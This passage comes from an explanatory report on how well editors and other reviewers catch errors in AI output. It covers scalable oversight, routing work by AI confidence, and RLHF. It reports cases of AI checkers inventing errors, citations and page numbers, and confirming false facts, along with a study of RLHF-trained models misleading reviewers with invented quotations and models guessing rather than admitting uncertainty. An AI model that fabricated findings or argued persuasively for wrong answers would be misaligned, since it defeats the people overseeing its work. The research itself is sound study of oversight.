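Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the averages cover all six cases, the errors probably lowered results on the affected cases by about twice as much.

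A medical degree and 20 hours of instruction didn't fully protect the doctors in the trial from errors in advice they were free to ignore. The trial can't show whether the instruction helped, because everyone had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Skill in checking is harder to isolate, but a dermatology study comes close. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking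 again.

In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%. Whether they kept it was closely linked to how they judged the citations.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Cases | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

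These physicians knew enough to answer correctly, but in 15 cases they gave up the right answer after judging that a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think the passages were often about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. An editor makes the same mistake when she opens a link, sees the right council and road, and doesn't notice that the page never mentions a plaque.

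The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't deliberately vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer and then read the passages generously. Either way, their judgement didn't protect them from a wrong answer in these cases, even though they knew dermatology.

### Does using AI erode skill?

If the Catch-22 argument is right, people will also get worse at working without AI. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least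 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large change in a short time for experienced doctors. But the study compared results before and after without a control group, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could explain some of the change.

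Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures where they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

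| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it, but the experienced group got no measurable benefit at any point. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI was introduced.

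The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The study counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed any decline in finding smaller ones. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and improvement over that time could have hidden some loss.

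Weak evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and found that the AI-trained group had better results in later colonoscopies. The study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so the result could easily reflect individual differences between them rather than the training.

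An editor who uses AI for some stories and not others is in a similar position to the Polish doctors. But spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from knowing the history of the wealth tax, and an editor won't forget that history in three months. The habit of opening the source may fade sooner. The greater risk for newsrooms is probably that junior reporters never acquire the knowledge, and neither colonoscopy study followed people long enough to measure that.

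AI could also free time for learning. Dagbladet has a tool that turns another outlet's story into a draft within seconds, and its manager described reporters who wrote three such stories in an evening while also doing more important journalism. The Dagbladet journalist said he now had more time for his own projects. Reporters' expertise could grow if they spend the saved hours interviewing people and reading documents, but it probably won't if editors ask them for more quick stories instead.

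Sánchez proposes regular tests of how well clinicians perform without AI. A newsroom could likewise test its editors once a year by planting errors for them to find without AI. If each year's errors were about equally hard to find, the results would show whether the editors were losing the skill.

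## Which aids help a reviewer find errors?

Planting errors shows a newsroom what its editors miss, but it doesn't help them find more. To do that, editors could use software that gathers evidence or marks doubtful passages, give some of the checking to another AI, or change the order in which they work. Researchers have tested several of these aids, and some made people worse at finding errors.

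### An AI checker against paid raters

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate. The study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer and measured how often other people, or an AI checker, reached the same verdict.

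The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on examples of people checking facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one and picked out useful quotations. It then explained what the evidence showed and gave a verdict on each claim. It rated a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The researchers recruited 475 people who weren't editors to do the same task. They found them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. These raters could search the web. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time on average. Each sentence had an average of five or six ratings, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time.

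These figures measure accuracy rather than the share of errors caught, but the checker still clearly outperformed the raters. A manager might conclude that the raters are no longer needed.

### Routing by confidence

The raters were more useful than that, because the checker was much less accurate on some sentences than on others, and its output could be used to identify them. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the badly formatted answers, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the checker's answer and the share of remaining runs that agreed with it as its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The checker was right more often when this score was high.

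Routing by confidence means accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the other sentences to people. At a threshold of 0.62, people received 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about one in seven. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, against 60.5% for the AI. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI must have been right about 92.4% of the time to reach its overall score. The combined accuracy is then

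$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 0.893.$$

So raters who were worse than the AI overall still improved the result, because they judged only the sentences where it was weakest. In a later round, raters judging the doubtful sentences also saw the checker's search results and the quotations it had chosen, but not its verdicts. Their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

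| Who gives the verdict | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts out of 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% | 478 |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with raters on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with evidence for the raters | 91.3% | 167 |

About 125 of the wrong verdicts in each of the last two rows are on sentences that no rater saw because the AI was confident, so better raters can't reduce that number. A checker that found Ben Black's prank every time it searched for Cwmbran's roundabouts would probably give the same wrong verdict in every run, with confidence close to 1. A newsroom that uses routing should therefore have people check some of the confident verdicts too. They should also check any sentence that could ruin someone if it were false, because the confidence score doesn't measure harm.

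The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences. A newsroom that had to choose its threshold in advance would probably gain a little less.

### Evidence without a verdict

To test which kind of help works best, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the checker's output. One saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the chosen quotations. Six saw combinations that included the checker's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

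On the 280 doubtful sentences, search results with quotations were the only aid that gave clearly better results than no aid. The table shows how individual raters did when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What the raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
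| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but many followed it when it was wrong, and the gain and loss nearly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this, although the display labelled low scores as low. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also overrelied on the AI, though the statistical evidence is weaker. Every group that had AI help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

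A busy rater can accept a verdict without thinking about it, but if she is given a quotation instead, she has to read it and decide what it shows. Jain and colleagues also suggest that a checker can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a checker rates the roundabout record accurate and quotes a page dated 1 April. An editor who sees only the verdict will probably pass the claim, while one who sees the quotation and the date may well guess that the page is an April Fools' joke.

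More material isn't always better, though. The search results alone and the debate neither helped nor misled the raters, who may have ignored them. The debate put twice as much text on the screen as any other kind of help. Raters who could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right were no more accurate overall, and those among them who saw the AI's verdicts still overrelied on them.

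The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The harm was very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared again among the raters who could earn a bonus. The benefit was less certain (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, at least one would produce a result that strong by chance nearly one time in five. Among raters who could earn a bonus, showing evidence made no significant difference. Every kind of help made people slower.

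### What changed with practice

The researchers later invited the same pool of raters back. Without help, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the time on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

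Practice probably explains some of the improvement, since many raters had done this task before and some had checked facts for other teams. Less able raters may also have dropped out. Whatever the cause, the help that suited beginners did little for the better raters, and some of it made them perform worse.

This also casts doubt on the 91.3%. Anyone from the earlier rounds could join the round that produced it, but the 89.3% came from first-round raters. In the later round, single raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, barely more than the 74.1% that practised raters achieved without evidence. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed. When they compared only practised raters, routing still beat the AI alone, but its result was almost the same without evidence (90.3%) as with it (90.5%).

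So the study supports sending people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable and hiding the AI's verdict from them. It gives experienced editors much less reason to expect that a tool that collects evidence will make them more accurate. The sentences and the checker are also old by now. With a better checker, people may do better than the AI on fewer sentences, and a newsroom would have to find out again which ones.

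### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind did the study as research on amplified oversight, not to help newsrooms. Amplified oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge AI output that they would judge poorly alone. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters can't recognise a false answer, training may reward answers that only look good. This becomes more likely as models take on harder tasks.

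Raters with an AI assistant may not do better than the assistant alone, because a rater who adopts its verdicts adds nothing to them. Jain and colleagues review earlier work that often ran into this problem. CriticGPT, a model that points out faults in computer code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debate between two AI systems helped people only when the systems had information that the people lacked.

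Routing avoids some of this by giving people the cases where their judgement is better than the AI's, but it depends on knowing which cases those are. Jain and colleagues could measure that because they had correct answers from trained raters, and they expect such answers to become harder to obtain as models improve. Editors usually have less trouble getting correct answers because they can check with a source, for example by asking the council whether it put up a plaque.

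### Highlighting likely errors

A simpler aid is to mark the doubtful words in a draft and leave the checking to the reader. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes an experiment in which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried this on Accenture's research staff. The 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*) had 70 hours to write two short company profiles, and could use as much or as little as they liked of a text by ChatGPT.

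One group received the text without any marks. A second group saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of requested things that ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw both, plus probably correct statements in purple.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the group without marks missed 31% more errors in the first profile than the groups with marks, and 10% more in the second. The marks helped much more with omissions. People found 17% of omissions without marks, 54% with marks for errors and omissions, and 48% when the text also had purple marks.

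The blue list helped people find omissions by showing them the missing items, which it could do only because those items were in the request. If an editor asks for a summary of a report and doesn't mention the report's main reservation, a tool that compares the summary with her request won't detect that the reservation is missing.

The purple marks seem to have slowed people down without helping them. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer over the first profile and 61% longer over the second than people who saw no marks. The difference wasn't statistically significant for people who saw only errors and omissions marked.

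A real tool would probably do worse, because people helped to place these marks and the researchers knew where many of the errors were. A program that marks errors by itself will miss some. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of this task, even the best model had difficulty detecting subtle unsupported content.

It therefore matters whether editors catch the errors that a tool misses. The experiment could have measured this, because the researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't give a separate result for them. If editors overlook unmarked errors as the breast-screening readers overlooked unmarked cancers, highlighting could make editors less likely to catch the errors that are hardest to find.

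The finished profiles were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text by a measure of similar wording, so most people revised its draft instead of writing their own. All three groups answered similarly when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Renée Gosline of MIT, who takes this as a sign of overconfidence. But people can benefit from orange marks without learning anything about errors in general, so the answers may have been quite accurate.

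### Can a second AI do the checking?

If software has to find errors before it can mark them, a newsroom might prefer a list of the errors. Researchers have tested AI checkers with planted errors, as medical journals tested peer reviewers.

Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (for example, "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 errors in two papers submitted one at a time, and 18 of 30 in ten papers submitted in two small batches. In the other 48 papers, it found 4 of 144, or 2.8%.

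The AI returned a table of invented errors with page numbers instead of reporting that something had gone wrong. The table included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. The AI had apparently inferred what kind of error the researchers wanted and generated examples to match.

Batch size is unlikely to explain this result, although Parekh and colleagues describe it as a collapse under large batches. The model received the 48 papers eight at a time, and it had already found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. It also had to fetch every paper from a web link, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. If so, the test reveals little about how well Gemini reads a long file, but it shows that a model may write a convincing report on documents it hasn't read. An editor can reduce that risk by pasting the text into the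 request.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked two models for peer reviews. The reviews identified 12.1% of the errors. When also told to verify the paper, for example by checking the numbers in the abstract against the tables, the models identified 22.2%. Without this instruction, neither model detected any of the planted errors that reversed a trend. Providing the figures made detection worse, and half the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

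Neither test used a current model. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by March 2026. Alharbi used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, open models from an earlier generation, and the Pixtral version dates from November 2024. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, which may have given it an advantage over Qwen. The doubling is probably the more durable result, because it came from comparing the same models on the same papers.

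Newer models did much better in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). The test, run between March and June 2026, used ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each.

| Model | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. Litvak notes that companies have upgraded their models since the runs, and that small gaps between the scores are not meaningful. Claude helped design the test, and an AI decided which comments matched a planted error, while a person did only spot checks. But a larger study in eight fields, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), had a similar best score of 71.6%, according to Litvak. Its researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33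 to be definite errors, so some apparent misses in these tests may be correct decisions not to flag a sentence.

GPT-5.5 was tested on different papers and different errors from the medical reviewers who found about a third of the major errors in their papers. Litvak had also already discarded a first set of errors because the models found them too easily. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 is twice as good as those reviewers.

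Whether an AI review reports an error depends on the instruction as well as the model. In *ProReviewer* (2026), AI reviewers mentioned the single planted error in only 15% to 27% of 115 papers. The ProReviewer system recorded some of the errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review. A model writing a general review may omit an error it has found, so an editor should ask for a list of errors rather than an opinion of the draft.

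### False alarms and false reassurance

A long list of comments takes time to check, though. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Litvak didn't check the others. Some surely described real weaknesses in the original papers, but an editor with twenty minutes would have about 23 seconds for each comment. A news story is shorter and should get fewer comments, but the editor would still have to decide which ones called for a correction.

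A model's error flags can't help a reviewer choose which articles to check if it flags almost all of them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, flagged "clear errors" in almost all the published articles it was given. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged them in more than 90% of articles from six of the eight journals.

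A checker can also fail in the opposite way, by confirming something false. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted errors in notes on ten documents, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the notes against the documents. It detected 2 of the 39 planted errors, confirmed nine wrong publication dates, and gave page numbers for sentences that weren't in the documents. The model, tested in autumn 2024, is long out of date, but an editor reading such a report would have been worse off than with no report, because she'd have had a reason to stop looking for errors.

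Editors most need help comparing claims with their sources, but AI checkers can still fail at this when the source is on the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations. The models nearly always noticed when a citation named the wrong case, but in court opinions they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of citations to the wrong passage of the right case. They often treated a passage on the same topic as sufficient support. Dermatologists made much the same mistake with the passages they read, so an editor and her AI checker may well miss the same errors.

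*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models were most likely to miss errors in the middle of financial documents. Most of the models were small, so the finding may not apply to larger ones, but checking a long draft in sections takes little extra work.

A current AI model is therefore useful as an extra reader but unsafe as the only one. The editor can correct any real errors it finds, but she learns little when it finds none, since even the best model in Litvak's test missed 29 errors out of 100.

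### Matching quotations exactly

A program can check quotations without using a model. It searches the source for each quotation in the draft and flags any it can't find. It has to ignore trivial differences, such as curly and straight quotation marks, but it doesn't have to judge meaning. Google DeepMind built this into its checker, which could show raters only those quotations that matched the search results word for word.

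No trial has tested whether exact matching reduces the number of false quotations that newspapers publish. The case for it is that if the program has the right source and the words aren't there, the quotation isn't exact. Exact matching would have flagged the spliced quotation that a researcher in the think-aloud study accepted.

The match shows only that the words are in the source. It wouldn't have caught ChatGPT attributing Yulia Svyrydenko's words to President Zelensky, and it would have passed the quotation that Ben Black made up. It is also of little use for translated quotations or for interviews that a reporter has only as a recording.

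The same method works on an AI checker's findings. Parekh and colleagues point out that searching the papers for "telepathic squirrel" would have exposed the invention immediately. A newsroom could require the checker to copy out the sentence it objects to and the passage that contradicts it, and discard the objection if either quotation doesn't match its source. This would remove invented evidence but would not catch bad reasoning about real evidence.

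### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An editor can also mark the sentences she doubts before she opens the AI's comments. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that making people decide first can reduce overreliance on AI. Jain and colleagues didn't test this themselves, and there's no such evidence from newsrooms.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always protect people from the AI's errors. In one study, all the dermatologists answered alone first, but when the AI was wrong they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. They might have done worse without answering first, but the study had no group that skipped this step.

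Deciding first also helps editors because they can check the sentences they marked even if the AI flags none of them. An editor who starts from the AI's list may never read those sentences closely.

A list of common errors may help a reviewer decide what to mark. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who judged AI answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed false citations unprompted. One noticed only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. Experts identified more of the invented material when they had a list of error types. But the list also implied that there were errors to find, and that alone may have made them more careful.

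### Adding a second reader

The evidence for using more readers is stronger, though it comes from raters, not editors. In the first Google DeepMind round, majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% (84.7% in the study's appendix). On the doubtful sentences, raters with evidence were 75.1% accurate individually and 84.5% accurate by majority vote.

These votes usually involved several people, which few newspapers could afford for one story. Two editors who disagree have no majority, but the newspaper can hold any sentence that either of them doubts. This rule catches every error that either editor notices, but it also delays more true sentences.

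Different AI models often miss different errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. Adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. The seven remaining errors were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures, and no system flagged the omission.

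Two reviewers also add more to each other's work if they know different things. At TV2, a second intern might have passed the loaded phrase about the wealth tax too. For a road safety story, the imaginary newspaper would do better to show the draft to someone who has covered the council than to another general editor. It would also do better to withhold the first editor's notes until the second reviewer has finished.

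## How does the model's own behaviour make checking easier or harder?

Two drafts with the same errors can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. If a model writes about a town's road markings and notes that it found no traffic figures for the second year, the editor knows where to look. She has to find the weak parts herself if the model instead writes the same paragraph confidently and links to the council's home page. The usual ways developers test and train models tend to reward the second kind of draft.

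### How confident the wording is

A model's confidence helps a reviewer only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. An editor could then start with the claims the model was least sure of. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Both can be true of the same model, because it may have a usable signal of its own uncertainty and still write every sentence in the same confident tone.

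Hedged wording in news copy can hide whose doubt it expresses, though. If a draft says that new markings "may have contributed" to a fall in collisions, the editor can't tell whether the doubt belongs to Dr Rees, who led the survey, or to the model. The hedge has to stay if the doubt is hers, but if it's the model's, somebody should look up the answer and remove the hedge. A model that puts its own doubts in a separate note avoids the confusion.

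Readers don't always respond to signs of uncertainty by checking. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For some participants, colours showed where the model's certainty was high or low. These people trusted the answers less and spent less time on them than people who saw no marks, even when green marks for high certainty appeared alongside orange marks for low certainty. In the Accenture experiment, orange marks did help people find errors, but those participants had to write an accurate company profile, while Li and Aral's only had to rate what they read.

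A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, had a more encouraging result. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. However, the study had only six participants, and some of its other figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who hadn't opened the source accepted almost every answer with an irrelevant citation, but only about 62% of those with a relevant one.

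A larger question-answering experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of how the answer looked, and others accepted answers by default even though they could search the web. A newsroom therefore can't rely on the model's tone to make its editors check. The study also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This fits poorly with the advice to seek independent evidence, but it is a correlation, and the people who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways.

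### Why models guess

When a model guesses instead of indicating that it has no answer, the editor has to find any resulting error, which is much harder to see than a gap the reporter could have filled.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to both pretraining and post-training.

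In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text in a very large collection. The paper proves that this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. The idea is that a model which produced only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so producing them must be at least as hard as sorting them. Roughly,

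$$\text{error rate in generated text} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

The sorting test uses an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The bound is tightest when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones, and it assumes that the model is fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Birthdays meet the first condition because each has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model also can't work out a birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Local news depends on many facts of this kind, such as a councillor's age or the date of a planning meeting.

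The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct this. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because developers try to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong guess loses nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests in the paper give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some, but it can still score an honest admission below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

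Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of these main tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what this does to a model that is 60% sure.

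| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in most tests | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic is sound, and under ordinary scoring a model does better by guessing. It is less certain that this is the main reason today's models guess. The paper offers a proof and a survey of tests, but it doesn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether the model invents less. Users may prefer getting an answer, which would also push developers toward models that guess.

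It is also a proposal from researchers at a developer, not a description of how the developer's products behave. In the EBU and BBC's tests, the four assistants, including ChatGPT, rarely declined to answer. All four could search the web, but Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

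*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a program would be useless to a reporter. What matters in practice is when the model declines to answer. If it declines too readily, the reporter has to look everything up by hand and stops using the model.

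Guessing also makes answers more specific. A model that vaguely associates a birthday with autumn can score on a test by writing "30 September" but probably not by writing "sometime in autumn". The editor can check an exact date with one search, but the date also looks as if somebody has already checked it.

### When training rewards persuasion

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. They train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that the second model learns the raters' habits, including a frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

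Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a reviewer's job harder. They trained two small models with a version of RLHF, one for questions about long stories and articles and one for programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

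After the model was trained, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, and the catch rates below are 100% minus that share. The reading task has two rows because the researchers used two sources of ratings.

| Task | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
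|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbot answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The model's wrong answers became more convincing after training, and the reviewers made no less effort to check them. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's code. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for a wrong answer supported that answer throughout. In one case the model produced invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the reviewer gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

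Later work casts serious doubt on the original explanation of how the models came to do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the scoring model never saw the passage, so it couldn't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one. The model in training saw so little of the passage that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to give plausible answers instead.

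When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. When they removed the restored text, the newer model learned very little, but it didn't get worse at the task. They tested only the version with general ratings and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. They accept that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead, but think the original study probably greatly overstates the effect.

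*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen's team defend the design. They argue that some companies also have to cut long texts during training, and that a scoring model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to check a long source. The first point doesn't justify the claim to have studied standard practice, given how few questions the model could have answered. The second is more interesting for newsrooms because it suggests that a developer whose raters don't open the sources is training its model for reviewers who won't open them.

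The critique casts more doubt on the explanation for the reviewers' results than on the results themselves. Whatever made the trained model argue so well, reviewers with the passage in front of them caught far fewer of its wrong answers. They couldn't have read the whole passage in three minutes, and an editor with a long report and a deadline is often in the same position.

### Do citations make people check?

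A citation gives the reviewer somewhere to look, but it also suggests that the answer rests on evidence, whether or not she looks.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate how far they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either relevant links, taken from the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer, or links picked at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers added all the links after ChatGPT had written its reply, so even the relevant ones weren't the sources of the answers.

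Participants hovered over a link to see its address in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Counting this as checking is generous, since an address shows which site the link leads to but not whether the page supports the claim. Participants who checked tended to trust the answers less. They may have checked because they were suspicious, or become suspicious because of the addresses.

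Li and Aral also found that links raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. The rise in trust was significant on only three of the nine subjects, including inflation and whether AI will replace jobs.

Both experiments measured trust in an answer, not whether people could tell a wrong answer from a right one, so neither shows that links make people accept false statements. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did measure whether people could tell the difference, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult questions with definite answers, and responses from an imaginary model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it provided links.

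Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so the evidence for this is limited.

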